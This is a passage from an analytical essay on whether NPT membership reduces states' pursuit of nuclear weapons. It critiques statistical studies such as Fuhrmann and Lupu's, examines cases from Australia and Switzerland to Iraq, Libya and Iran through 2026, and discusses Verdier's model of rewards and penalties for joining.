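Fuhrmann and Lupu code pursuit as 1 in every year that a state is working on a bomb, not only in the year it starts, so their percentages are shares of country-years. The 1.14 per cent for members is therefore not the yearly risk that a member begins a weapons programme. Treating the percentages as yearly risks and compounding them over 30 years would give each member a 29 per cent chance of starting a programme and each non-member an 87 per cent chance. The 29 per cent figure would imply about 54 programmes among the 186 non-nuclear members, but CSIS counts five.

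Two quite different treaties could produce nearly the same percentages. In a hypothetical sample, 20 members and 20 non-members each have 30 years of data, or 600 country-years per group.

| Group | Programmes | Average length | Country-years of pursuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 4 | 10 years | 40 of 600 | 6.7% |
| Members, if the treaty prevents programmes | 1 | 7 years | 7 of 600 | 1.2% |
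| Members, if the treaty cuts programmes short | 4 | 1.75 years | 7 of 600 | 1.2% |

In the second row, membership stops three out of four programmes from starting. In the third, it stops none, but each one ends within a couple of years, perhaps because inspectors find it. Both would be achievements, but the difference would matter a great deal to a neighbour deciding whether to arm.

The same coding can count a success against the treaty. If inspections force a government to hide its work, and a bomb that would have taken seven years takes fourteen, the member's years of pursuit double. CSIS regards this kind of delay as one of the treaty's main benefits.

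### A handful of programmes

Counting country-years also makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. A government that has started a programme will probably still be running it the next year, so ten years of pursuit are closer to one decision than to ten.

In the first two rows of the table, outsiders account for 40 country-years of pursuit and members for 7. These come from only five countries, four outsiders and one member, and chance would produce a split at least that favourable to the treaty about 17 per cent of the time. If every country-year were independent, the probability of a split at least as favourable as 40 to 7 would be less than one in a million. Researchers normally adjust for repeated observations of the same country, but the usual adjustments are unreliable when only a few countries ever show the outcome.

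The real numbers are not much larger. Depending on the count, between ten and fifteen countries sought their first nuclear weapons at some point between 1970 and 2000. Governments kept most of these programmes secret, and historians still argue about when they began and ended. Bressler, citing work by Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan, warns that recoding a few events can change a study's main finding.

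In the invented sample, a single archival discovery could change the estimate substantially. Outsiders pursue weapons almost six times as often as members. If archival evidence showed that the one member's programme had begun five years earlier than previously thought, the ratio would fall to 3.3. If it instead showed that a second member had run a ten-year programme, the ratio would fall to about 2.4.

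Undiscovered weapons programmes could bias the result in either direction. Members have more reason than outsiders to hide a programme, because it would break the treaty, but they are also more likely to have inspectors who might find it. Concealment seems to have had the larger effect for most of 1970 to 2000, since inspectors mainly checked declared material until the 1990s and many members had no safeguards agreement in force. If so, the data miss more programmes among members than among outsiders, and the result somewhat overstates the treaty's effect.

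### How much could hidden intentions explain?

Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their model imperfectly measures how much a state wanted nuclear weapons in a given year. They tested how strong an unobserved confounder would have to be to overturn their result. According to Bressler, it would have to be quite strong to change the direction of the effect. However, a confounder too weak to reverse the effect could still account for most of it.

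The earlier formula for splitting the gap between members and outsiders into constraint and selection can be applied here by assuming that only governments that want nuclear weapons pursue them, and that without a treaty they do so in half of all years. The outsiders' pursuit rate of 6.65 per cent then means that 13.3 per cent of them wanted weapons. The treaty's effect depends on how many of the matched members also wanted weapons, which nobody observed.

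| Matched members that want weapons | Their pursuit without the treaty | Selection (points) | Constraint (points) | Cut in members' pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% | 6.65% | 0 | 5.51 | 83% |
| 9% | 4.5% | 2.15 | 3.36 | 75% |
| 4% | 2% | 4.65 | 0.86 | 43% |
| 2.3% | 1.14% | 5.51 | 0 | None |

The top row takes Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate at face value, which assumes that matching removed every relevant difference between members and outsiders. In the third row, selection accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap, yet the treaty still prevents 43 per cent of the weapons pursuit that would otherwise have occurred among its members. Only the bottom row describes a treaty that purely screens, and it requires the desire for weapons to be almost six times as common among outsiders as among the members matched with them.

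A difference that large is quite possible before matching. In the earlier hypothetical example of screening, the desire for nuclear weapons was nearly eight times as common among states outside the treaty. Matching should shrink the difference, but the amount depends on how well a government's attitude to treaties in general predicts its attitude to nuclear weapons.

A score based on 280 treaties, most of them about other subjects, could easily miss a government's objection to giving up one particular weapon. India and Pakistan both ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1974, the year of India's first nuclear test. Each objected to giving up nuclear weapons rather than to arms control as such. The middle rows of the table therefore seem more plausible than either end, although the data do not establish which row is right.

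A narrower measure might work better. Kaplow (2015) built a nonproliferation score, which estimates a state's preferences from non-proliferation agreements alone and so comes closer to measuring the motive that matters. But states join some of these agreements because they already belong to the NPT, so the score partly measures the consequences of membership. Matching on it could remove some of the effect that the researcher wants to find.

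### Almost nobody left to compare

The number of states outside the treaty fell throughout the period. Williams and Wolfsthal (2005) count 64 members in 1970 and 124 more by 2005, including France and China. By 2000 only Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan remained outside, and all but Cuba had nuclear weapons. Cuba was therefore the only non-nuclear outsider that researchers could compare with that year's non-nuclear members.

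Matching country-years can address the shortage of non-members by pairing, for example, a member in 1996 with a non-member in 1976. But between those years the Cold War ended, the superpowers changed their policies towards allies and clients, and inspectors gained more authority. Unless the other variables account for all of these changes, the estimate of the treaty's effect will include their effects too.

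*PanelMatch* (2025) describes software for data that follow many units over time. It notes that traditional matching methods are limited to cross-sectional data, which cover a single moment. The software implements an approach by Kosuke Imai, In Song Kim and Erik Wang. It matches each unit entering treatment with others that have the same treatment history but remain untreated at that moment, then compares how their outcomes change afterwards.

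For the NPT, this would mean comparing a state that joined in 1975 with similar states still outside the treaty that year, and following both. That removes the difference between eras and focuses the comparison on what happened around the time of joining. It would not identify a government that joined because it had just given up on the bomb. For states that joined in the 1990s, there would be hardly any comparisons.

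Whatever the matching method, most of the usable evidence comes from the 1970s and 1980s, and there is reason to doubt that it applies to other periods. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow points out that most research assumes the causes of proliferation were the same in 2010 as in 1945. He fitted statistical models to data from one span of years, tested how well they predicted proliferation in other periods, then moved the span forward and repeated the test. If the causes were constant, a model built on one period should predict the others about equally well, apart from chance. His results suggest that the causes have changed.

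He thought several changes might have caused such a shift, including the arrival of the non-proliferation regime, easier access to nuclear technology and a different strategic environment. The exercise weakens any claim that an average for 1970 to 2000 describes membership's effect today, though it does not isolate the treaty's part in the shift. As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Fuhrmann and Lupu's analysis or extended it to later years.

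### When the treaty changes outsiders too

The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* lists the treaty's inability to stop India, Israel and Pakistan from getting nuclear weapons among the issues that still divide its members. But in a statistical comparison of members with non-members, the same three countries count as evidence in the treaty's favour, because they raise the rate at which non-members pursue weapons.

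Matching assumes that an outsider shows what a similar member would have done without the treaty, which is reasonable only if the treaty left outsiders' conduct unchanged. But outsiders' neighbours have promised not to build nuclear weapons, their suppliers follow export rules that grew up around the NPT, and other governments may judge them by its standards. American sanctions could also restrain both members and outsiders, and H-Diplo/ISSF credits Nicholas Miller's account of those sanctions with allowing for selection effects.

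If the treaty made outsiders more cautious, the comparison understates its effect. For example, if both groups in the matched sample would have pursued weapons in 10 per cent of country-years without the NPT, the treaty would have reduced pursuit by 8.86 percentage points among members and 3.35 among outsiders. The observed gap of 5.51 points would then understate the treaty's effect on members by more than a third.

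The observed gap could also overstate the treaty's effect. Export controls may push an outsider that would have bought foreign reactor fuel to build its own enrichment plant, which brings it closer to a bomb. If outsiders would have pursued weapons in only 4 per cent of country-years without the treaty, and matched members would have done the same, the true reduction among members would be 2.86 percentage points, about half the observed gap. For most outsiders, however, the treaty seems more likely to discourage the pursuit of weapons, because having fewer nuclear-armed neighbours removes a strong reason to want a bomb.

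Members also influence each other's compliance. Kaplow (2014) argues that when a government is unsure whether other members are complying, news about the treaty's record can change its own decision, and he reasons similarly about joining. A chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb* applies this argument to the NPT, predicting that members will comply more as years pass with few violations and cheat more when they see evidence of widespread cheating. The chapter finds support for this in Japan's debates about nuclear weapons and in data on members' weapons programmes.

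These tests include only members, so differences between members and outsiders cannot produce the result. But if demand for nuclear weapons fell everywhere for some other reason, the treaty's record would improve and members would comply more, even if no government looked at the record.

If Kaplow is right that one government's restraint helped to produce another's, the usual practice of treating the 186 non-nuclear members as independent tests of the treaty is a mistake. A regression that counts a well-publicised violation as one more case could also understate the damage, because the violation would weaken every other member's reason to comply.

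### Bressler's case that statistics may never settle it

Secrecy and small numbers make the NPT hard to study, but Bressler thinks they are the lesser problem. Even with accurate and plentiful data, researchers would still face the fact that governments chose whether to join. He describes three types of member:

- Type 1 never wanted nuclear weapons. It joins gladly, gains access to civilian technology and avoids other governments' disapproval. The treaty changes nothing about its weapons policy.
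- Type 2 was planning to pursue weapons but joined reluctantly, because of pressure from allies, the offer of technology and the fear of becoming a pariah. Once inside, it cannot pursue them, because inspectors are watching and other states are willing to enforce the treaty.
- Type 3 joined under leaders who meant it. Later leaders want a bomb and regret the decision, but leaving would mean expelling inspectors and so announcing their plans.

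All three types appear in the data as members without a bomb. Asking countries which type they are would not help, since types 2 and 3 have strong reason to pose as type 1. Other governments may also wrongly suspect a sincere type 1 country of being type 2 or 3.

Type 3 is the easiest to study, because a change of leadership is public and often has nothing to do with the treaty. Grieco and colleagues used changes of government to study the IMF's Article VIII. This design is harder to apply to nuclear weapons, because a shift from left to right is a much weaker sign of whether a government wants a bomb than of whether it wants currency controls.

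Type 2 combines the effect of an ally's pressure with the effect of the treaty itself. As the cases of South Korea and Taiwan suggested, an ally that can push a government into joining a treaty may also be able to stop it from building a bomb even if there were no treaty. The treaty constrains a type 2 state only to the extent that inspections or the wider threat of enforcement do something the ally could not have done alone.

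Bressler concludes that the NPT's effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified" question, a term the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke use for questions that no experiment could answer, even an ideal one. The question does not fit that definition, because Bressler describes two experiments that would answer it, rerunning history without the treaty and assigning membership at random. His objection is that nobody can carry them out, which leaves open the possibility that membership was at some point determined by something close to chance.

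Decolonisation might provide an instrument for estimating the treaty's effect. Britain was an original party, so its former colonies could inherit membership when they became independent, as Fiji and the Bahamas did. France did not join until 1992, so colonies that left it in the 1970s had no membership to inherit. Which empire had ruled a small country probably had little bearing on whether it wanted a bomb. But hardly any of these countries could have built one, so the method would measure the treaty's effect where it was almost certainly zero.

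A useful instrumental variable would have to affect the decision to join the treaty in countries that had both the means to build a bomb and some interest in doing so. Those countries considered the decision most carefully and faced the most foreign pressure over it, so it is hard to find a chance event that influenced it.

Bressler rates Fuhrmann and Lupu's analysis more highly than his conclusion might suggest, calling it the most credible statistical answer so far and strong evidence of a large effect if hidden differences are limited. Their result makes it harder to maintain that the treaty did nothing, since a sceptic now has to propose a large difference in intentions that remains after matching on hundreds of treaty decisions. It is much weaker evidence for the specific estimate of an 83 per cent reduction.

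For questions that statistics can't answer, he recommends detailed histories of individual countries, which can use cabinet papers, interviews and scientists' testimony to work out what a government wanted when it joined. Historians face some of the same obstacles, including programmes whose start and end nobody can date precisely. But they can sometimes distinguish a type 1 country from a type 2, which no regression on membership can do.

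## Treaty members that had wanted nuclear weapons

The selection objection rests on the factual claim that most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never wanted nuclear weapons. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, provides figures for a rough check. He found that some 31 countries had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver.

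The table removes the nine countries that have nuclear weapons today and compares the remainder with the 185 non-nuclear members other than North Korea.

| What counts as having wanted nuclear weapons | Bleek's count | Without today's nine nuclear-armed states | Share of 185 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least explored a programme | 31 | 22 | 12% |
| Launched a programme | 17 | 8 | 4% |
| Acquired deliverable weapons | 10 | 1 | 0.5% |

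South Africa is the only country in the last row. The shares are probably slightly too high, because Taiwan and Yugoslavia usually appear on such lists and neither is currently a party to the treaty.

Even on the broadest definition, about 88 per cent of non-nuclear members have no known history of exploring a bomb, so the objection is right about the membership as a whole. It is weaker for the members that could have built one. CSIS puts their number in the dozens. If there are 50, and they include most of the 22 members that explored a bomb, then nearly half of them looked into nuclear weapons at some point.

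### What counts as wanting the bomb

Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which adapts Bleek's data, defines a country as "considering" nuclear weapons if its leaders explore whether getting them is possible and desirable, or if they build up relevant capabilities without a dedicated programme. A country is "pursuing" them if it has an active programme to acquire them or to be able to build them at short notice. A government could therefore count as pursuing nuclear weapons without ever intending to assemble one.

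Researchers also disagree about individual countries. Jo and Gartzke code Australia and Egypt as never having had a weapons programme, and treat Australia's part in Britain's nuclear work in the 1950s as a joint project. A summary of Bleek's paper on its co-publisher's website gives 16 programmes instead of 17. Our World in Data does not count Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as having possessed nuclear weapons, because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons on their soil. Including them would raise the count in the last row of the table from one country to four.

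A country that gave up on nuclear weapons before joining is evidence of screening, while one that started a weapons programme after joining shows that both screening and constraint can fail. The ten countries below include the best-known examples of each.

| Country | Joined | Weapons-related work before joining | Weapons-related work after joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1973 | Sought weapons from Britain; planned a dual-use reactor | None known |
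| Switzerland | 1977 | Official studies and planning from 1945 | Small planning committee until 1988 |
| South Africa | 1991 | Built six weapons and dismantled them | None known |
| Argentina | 1995 | Secret enrichment plant; purpose disputed | None known |
| Brazil | 1998 | Secret enrichment; apparent test shaft | None known |
| Iraq | 1969 | None known | Covert programme, exposed in 1991 |
| Syria | 1969 | None known | Suspected reactor, bombed in 2007 |
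| Iran | 1970 | None known | Organised work until 2003, which Iran denies |
| Romania | 1970 | None known | Covert research in the 1980s |
| Libya | 1975 | Reportedly tried to buy a bomb | Covert programme until 2003 |

Four of the ten worked on weapons only before joining, and four only afterwards. Libya did both, and so did Switzerland if a planning committee counts. If "wanted" means launching a dedicated programme, Australia and Switzerland no longer qualify, and the members that cheated outnumber those that gave up before joining. A looser definition reverses this, because it adds countries such as Norway and Italy, which had lost interest well before they joined.

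### The country Betts could not name

Richard Betts pressed the selection objection in 1999 by asking for an example of a country that would have sought nuclear weapons but held back, or had to stop, because of the treaty. He argued that someone should be able to name one if the treaty prevented proliferation, but he could think of none.

A single country would be enough to refute him. It would need the means to build a bomb and a government that seriously considered building one while the country was a member, and that would probably have gone ahead without the treaty. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a government that decides against the bomb usually has several reasons, such as cost, an ally's protection and fear of provoking a neighbour.

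Betts's failure to think of an example is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because many governments keep their nuclear files closed. Where the treaty worked best, officials may have dropped the idea of getting nuclear weapons so early that they wrote little down.

A case study can try to separate screening from constraint by using the order of events. The researcher first establishes from archives what a government wanted before it joined the treaty, then finds a later shock that made nuclear weapons more valuable to it, such as a rival's test or the loss of an ally. Finally, the researcher checks whether officials reconsidered the bomb and whether the treaty was a factor in their decision.

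If the treaty only screens, a member should respond to the shock much as a similar outsider would. If it constrains, there should be some evidence that it got in the way of a proposal, such as a minister asking how the country could withdraw or a scientist complaining that inspectors would notice. A lack of such evidence is hard to interpret, because the shock may have been too weak to change anyone's mind, or officials may have regarded the treaty as so settled that nobody raised the question.

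The evidence has to come from private papers where possible, because public statements about nuclear weapons can be worthless. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) opens with two such statements. In 1974 Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said that a country satisfied with its conventional arms would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme. He had started Pakistan's weapons programme two years earlier. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, called building a bomb "stupid" because Brazil faced no threats. He may well have meant it, but during those years his navy was secretly learning to enrich uranium, officially for submarines.

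### Australia's change of government

Australian governments had shown serious interest in acquiring nuclear weapons. In the 1950s they let Britain test nuclear weapons in Australia and explored buying some from Britain. John Gorton, prime minister from 1968 to 1971, distrusted the treaty and backed a reactor at Jervis Bay that could have produced plutonium as well as electricity. His government signed the treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it. His successor shelved the reactor. Gough Whitlam's Labor government ratified the treaty in January 1973, weeks after winning an election.

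The obvious interpretation is that Australia's ratification reflected the election result. Like the reforming finance minister in the dispute over currency restrictions, Whitlam already favored the policy that the treaty required. He did not want a bomb and would not have built one even outside the treaty.

The treaty may have influenced Australia even before ratification. Gorton's cabinet could have left the nuclear option open for years without discussing it, but the treaty forced ministers to choose. It also gave the diplomats who favoured signing a concrete argument against the atomic energy officials who did not. That debate may have contributed to the reactor's cancellation.

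India's nuclear test in May 1974 was only a weak version of the shock that the case-study method requires for Australia, which had no quarrel with India and relied on an American alliance. A test by Indonesia would have been far more alarming. The fact that Australia did not reconsider acquiring nuclear weapons in 1974 is therefore little evidence of whether the treaty was restraining it.

The change of government in 1975 is more informative. Malcolm Fraser returned to power the conservative parties that had refused to ratify the treaty under Gorton. Fraser kept the treaty, and in 1977 his government announced that it would sell uranium to non-nuclear states only if they belonged to it. Uranium exporters soon had a commercial reason to defend the treaty. But there is no sign that anyone in Fraser's cabinet seriously proposed a bomb, so there may have been no ambition for the treaty to restrain.

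### Switzerland's seven-year wait

Switzerland wanted to keep the option of nuclear weapons for longer. Its government began studying them in 1945 and declared in 1958 that the army should have them if necessary. Voters rejected a ban in 1962. Switzerland signed the treaty in 1969 but did not ratify it until 1977, three years after India's nuclear test. Its response to the test can therefore show how the Swiss weighed joining after a setback for non-proliferation, but not how the treaty constrained Switzerland as a full member.

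The timing of Switzerland's ratification fits Kaplow's argument that states join once they expect others to comply. West Germany and Italy, two neighbours with the industry to build a bomb, ratified in 1975, and Switzerland followed less than two years later. If the Swiss were waiting for their neighbours, they still saw some value in the option of building a bomb, which counts against the claim that members never wanted it. In that case, the treaty reduced Swiss demand for weapons by binding Switzerland's neighbours.

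A less flattering explanation is that the Swiss gave up on a bomb because of technical failure and because they could no longer afford one, and that they were then slow to ratify the treaty. A 1964 scandal over the cost of Mirage fighter jets had made parliament wary of expensive weapons, and an accident wrecked an experimental reactor at Lucens in January 1969, ten months before Switzerland signed. Foreign suppliers also tightened their rules after India's nuclear test, which made membership more useful to a country that needed fuel for its power stations.

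The best clue about what membership changed is the committee that continued Swiss nuclear planning until 1988, 11 years after Switzerland ratified the treaty. A government that had never cared about the bomb would have had no reason to keep the committee that long. Yet Switzerland did not revive its plans in the early 1980s, when tension between the superpowers rose sharply and both were deploying new missiles in Europe. The treaty may have been one reason. Betts was looking for a country that would have sought nuclear weapons but held back because of the treaty. Showing that Switzerland was one would require minutes of meetings in which officials considered reviving the plans and cited the treaty as a reason not to.

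### Members that gave up first

South Africa, Argentina and Brazil had much more advanced nuclear work, and all three joined the treaty in the 1990s. Wellerstein, in *Proliferation, Nuclear*, notes that South Africa developed a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the 1990s. By then Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and President F. W. de Klerk was preparing to end apartheid. His government dismantled the weapons before it joined in 1991 and did not reveal until 1993 that they had existed.

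South Africa decided to disarm before it joined the treaty, so its case looks like screening. But de Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation, and it could join only as a non-nuclear state. If he disarmed partly in order to join, this was anticipatory compliance, like a government lifting currency restrictions before it accepts Article VIII. The treaty would then be partly responsible for the disarmament, even though it happened before South Africa was a member. However, the changes in Angola and Moscow were probably enough on their own to make him disarm, since they removed the enemy the weapons were for.

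The treaty can explain less about Argentina and Brazil. Both returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, and Brazil's 1988 constitution restricted nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants, and by 1994 they had accepted full international safeguards. When Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, they were already doing almost everything it required.

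A treaty that required little of these countries when they joined could still constrain a later government. In 2009 Brazil's vice-president, José Alencar, said publicly that nuclear weapons would give the country deterrence and respect, but nothing came of the remark. The treaty barred Brazil from building them, but so did its constitution, and the country had no obvious enemy. The remark was too casual to show whether any of these would have stopped a serious attempt.

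### Members that cheated

Iraq shows how close a treaty member could get to building a nuclear weapon. According to CSIS, investigators found a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium after the 1991 war. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms enough for one weapon. Experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. Much of the uranium was research reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied under safeguards. Inspectors knew about the fuel, but Iraq planned to divert it between their visits.

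Saddam Hussein tried to build nuclear weapons even though Iraq belonged to the treaty. Membership did affect how he went about it, because hiding the work from inspectors and suppliers pushed Iraq towards slow enrichment methods that it could build largely by itself. Israel's bombing of the safeguarded Osirak reactor in 1981 seems to have made Iraq more determined, and many historians date the serious weapons effort to the months that followed. Membership had not protected the reactor, and Iranian politicians now make the same complaint about their own nuclear sites.

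The treaty failed to screen out Libya, which ratified it in 1975 after Muammar Gaddafi had reportedly tried to buy a bomb from China. He later bought centrifuge equipment and a weapon design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Inspectors did not uncover the programme, and Gaddafi gave it up in December 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States. Sanctions and American pressure explain his decision better than the treaty does.

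Nicolae Ceaușescu's government in Romania ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, but his scientists later did covert weapons research and separated a tiny quantity of plutonium in 1985. The government that replaced him reported this to the IAEA in 1992. Neither screening nor constraint worked as intended, because the same ruler accepted the obligation and then broke it. The work never got far, perhaps because Romania feared inspectors, though its shortage of money in the 1980s could also explain this.

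These programmes are evidence against the claim that treaty members had no interest in nuclear weapons. They do not meet Betts's request for an example of a country that the treaty stopped, because most of them ended for other reasons: a war in Iraq, a revolution in Romania and a political bargain in Libya.

### Iran as the current test

Iran may come close to being a member that wanted nuclear weapons but that the treaty restrained. CSIS notes that outside governments knew little about Iran's nuclear programme until IAEA reports began to describe it in detail in 2003. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of international pressure. Inspections under the treaty helped to create that pressure. But the United States had invaded Iraq a few months earlier over suspected weapons, and Iran's leaders may have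 stopped because they feared an invasion too.

Since June 2025, the case for a bomb has become much stronger from Tehran's point of view. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), Tabnak's Persian text of an IAEA report, describes the events. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. A deal reached in Cairo in September set out how inspections would work, but Iran declared it void on 20 November.

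The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. According to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026), Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war in June, but the 60 days allowed for a final agreement ran out in August and the fate of the talks was unclear. A government in this position has obvious reasons to want a nuclear deterrent, whatever Iran intended when it joined the treaty in 1970.

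Nobody outside Iran can say whether it has acted on those reasons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* puts Iran's stockpile before the 2025 strikes at about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 264 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Murphy's (2026) *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* reported in November that the stockpile was still unaccounted for and that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station in the previous quarter.

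Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Support for leaving the treaty has grown since the second war began. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* describes a bill introduced in the spring that would withdraw Iran from the treaty, repeal the law that implemented the 2015 nuclear deal and endorse nuclear cooperation with friendly countries. A spokesman for parliament's national security committee complained that the treaty had not protected Iran from attack by nuclear powers. In September another member of parliament called for nuclear tests, and by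 October the spokesman had counted ten withdrawal proposals, as Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است* reports.

The decision to leave the treaty rests with Iran's leadership rather than parliament. The committee's chairman said in late November that parliament would act quickly once the leadership had decided, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, told Al Jazeera in September that the decision would depend on Washington's behaviour. He said Iran still held to the late supreme leader Ali Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons, but that nobody knew what would happen in future. In Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026), a Russian state media report from November, he suggested that Iran could leave if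 fighting resumed. Some of this talk is surely bargaining, since a threat to leave is useful only while Iran is a member.

As of early December 2026, Iran had not announced a withdrawal. The former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian, whose argument Tabnak summarises, gives a reason for staying that would mean the treaty constrains Iran. He argues that if Iran left and set out to build a bomb, it could become more exposed to attack before it had a working deterrent, and it would lose valuable legal and diplomatic protection. Some of that protection is visible at the IAEA. Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* reports that Russia, China and Niger voted against the board's referral of Iran to the Security Council in September, which passed with 23 votes. Kommersant reports that the Kremlin does not want Iran to leave the treaty.

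A country that had never joined would not face the consequences of leaving, so if those consequences are holding Iran back, the treaty is constraining it. The fear of attack is a weaker argument that the treaty constrains Iran, because the United States and Israel have bombed Iran twice while it was a member and would presumably bomb an Iranian weapons programme outside the treaty too. The treaty adds the requirement to give three months' notice of withdrawal, so they would know when to expect such a programme.

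Other explanations fit Iran's conduct just as well. Its leaders may still not want a bomb, as they say. They may want one but lack the means, since the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Or they may be working on one in secret. A government that had decided to build a bomb would have good reason to stay in the treaty and keep inspectors out, because doing so attracts less attention than formally withdrawing. Researchers who record only membership and known weapons work could still code Iran in 2026 as a member that abstained.

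Inspectors could narrow the possibilities by returning and accounting for the 440 kilograms. Finding out why Iran held back, if it did, would require records of what its leaders said to one another. If those records show that they wanted a bomb but rejected it because leaving the treaty would have revealed their plans, Iran will be an example of the kind Betts could not name. If the leaders were waiting for new centrifuges, the treaty did little to cause the delay.

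## Whether rewards and pressure explain membership

The second step of the selection objection is that rewards and pressure explain little about why treaty members have no nuclear weapons, because most of them never wanted any. This is true of the average member. Tuvalu, for example, did not need to be persuaded. But it may be false of marginal joiners, the states that joined only because of rewards or pressure. Even if there are few of them, they could include many of the countries most able to build nuclear weapons.

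Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the 185 non-nuclear members would not have joined without rewards or pressure. Rewards and pressure then explain 11 per cent of the membership. If 50 members could build a bomb and 15 of them are among those 20, the share for capable states is 30 per cent. If only ten members would have pursued weapons outside the treaty and eight of them are among the 20, the share for those ten is 80 per cent.

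Most countries of concern did not ratify the treaty at first, as the political scientist Nicholas Miller notes in a roundtable on his book *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). He lists West Germany, Japan, South Korea, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. But joining late does not prove that a country needed rewards or pressure to join. Argentina and Brazil had given up their nuclear ambitions, largely for their own reasons, before they joined.

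### Why some states need more persuading

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models which states join readily, which need rewards or pressure to join, and which stay out. He treats the treaty's sponsors as a single player, which assumes that Washington and Moscow acted together. The sponsors first announce their terms. The other states come in pairs of rivals, such as Argentina and Brazil. One state in each pair accepts or refuses the terms, and then its rival chooses. Finally, each state that accepted decides whether to comply or cheat.

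How much a state gives up by complying depends on its rivalry. Let *z* be both the benefit of being the only one of two rivals with nuclear weapons and the harm of being the only one without them. Let *c* be the cost of building them. A state that arms alone gets *z* − *c*, and its rival gets −*z*. If both arm, each gets −*c*, and if neither does, each gets zero. A state therefore gains *z* − *c* by arming, whatever its rival does.

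To bring it in, the sponsors must cancel that advantage with a reward for joining, *a*, and a penalty for staying out, *d*:

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

They must also stop it from joining and then cheating. If a cheat escapes detection with probability *q*, and one who is caught loses the reward and suffers a further penalty *s*, the condition is:

(1 − *q*)(*a* + *s*) ≥ *z* − *c*

Suppose *z* is 10 and *c* is 3, so a state gains 7 by arming. If the penalty for staying out is 2, the reward for joining must be at least 5. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a cheat who is caught must lose 14, which is the reward of 5 plus a penalty of 9. If they catch only one in five, the penalty must be 30.

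A treaty whose sponsors recruit mainly by threats needs tougher enforcement afterwards. If the sponsors raise the penalty for staying out from 2 to 6, they can cut the reward for membership from 5 to 1. But members then have less to lose by cheating, so the penalty for cheating must rise from 9 to 13.

The sponsors can offer every state the same treaty or bargain with each one separately. A common treaty takes only one negotiation, but the sponsors must pay every signatory as much as the most reluctant one requires. Separate deals avoid overpaying but require a negotiation with each state. Suppose ten states need compensation of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units, each negotiation costs 2.5 units, and the sponsors value each state's abstention at 10.

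| Compensation needed | What the sponsors do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Offer one treaty that pays 3 to each | Extending it to the third state costs 5, and a separate deal would cost 5.5 |
| 4 to 7 | Make a separate deal with each | Extending the treaty to the fourth state would cost 7, and a separate deal costs 6.5 |
| 8 to 10 | Leave them out and punish them | A deal with the eighth state would cost 10.5, more than its abstention is worth |

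Punishing the last group does not change its behaviour, but the threat of punishment makes it cheaper to recruit everyone else.

Verdier puts Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco among the states that would have settled for much less than the treaty gave them. The middle group is mostly countries under superpower protection, including South Korea and Taiwan. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the last group. India would have joined only if the nuclear powers disarmed, which Verdier thinks they could not do without weakening their promises to defend other countries.

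In the model's example, the first state receives 3 units for something it would have done for 1. Even a well-designed policy would therefore reward many states that needed little persuading. Contrary to the objection's second step, their indifference to nuclear weapons is not evidence that the policy failed, because the policy's success depends on the middle group.

But Verdier assumes that the sponsors know how much each state wants nuclear weapons, which removes the secrecy that makes the real problem hard. In his model, no member cheats if the sponsors set their terms correctly, but several members of the real treaty did cheat. The real sponsors also failed to punish outsiders consistently. Verdier himself notes that the Carter administration exempted India from sanctions and that the Reagan administration gave Pakistan full military aid.

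### Who ratified sooner

Verdier tested the model on the dates when countries ratified the treaty. In his preferred version, 151 of 157 countries ratified during the period he studied. He estimated how each characteristic affected the rate at which countries that had not yet ratified did so.

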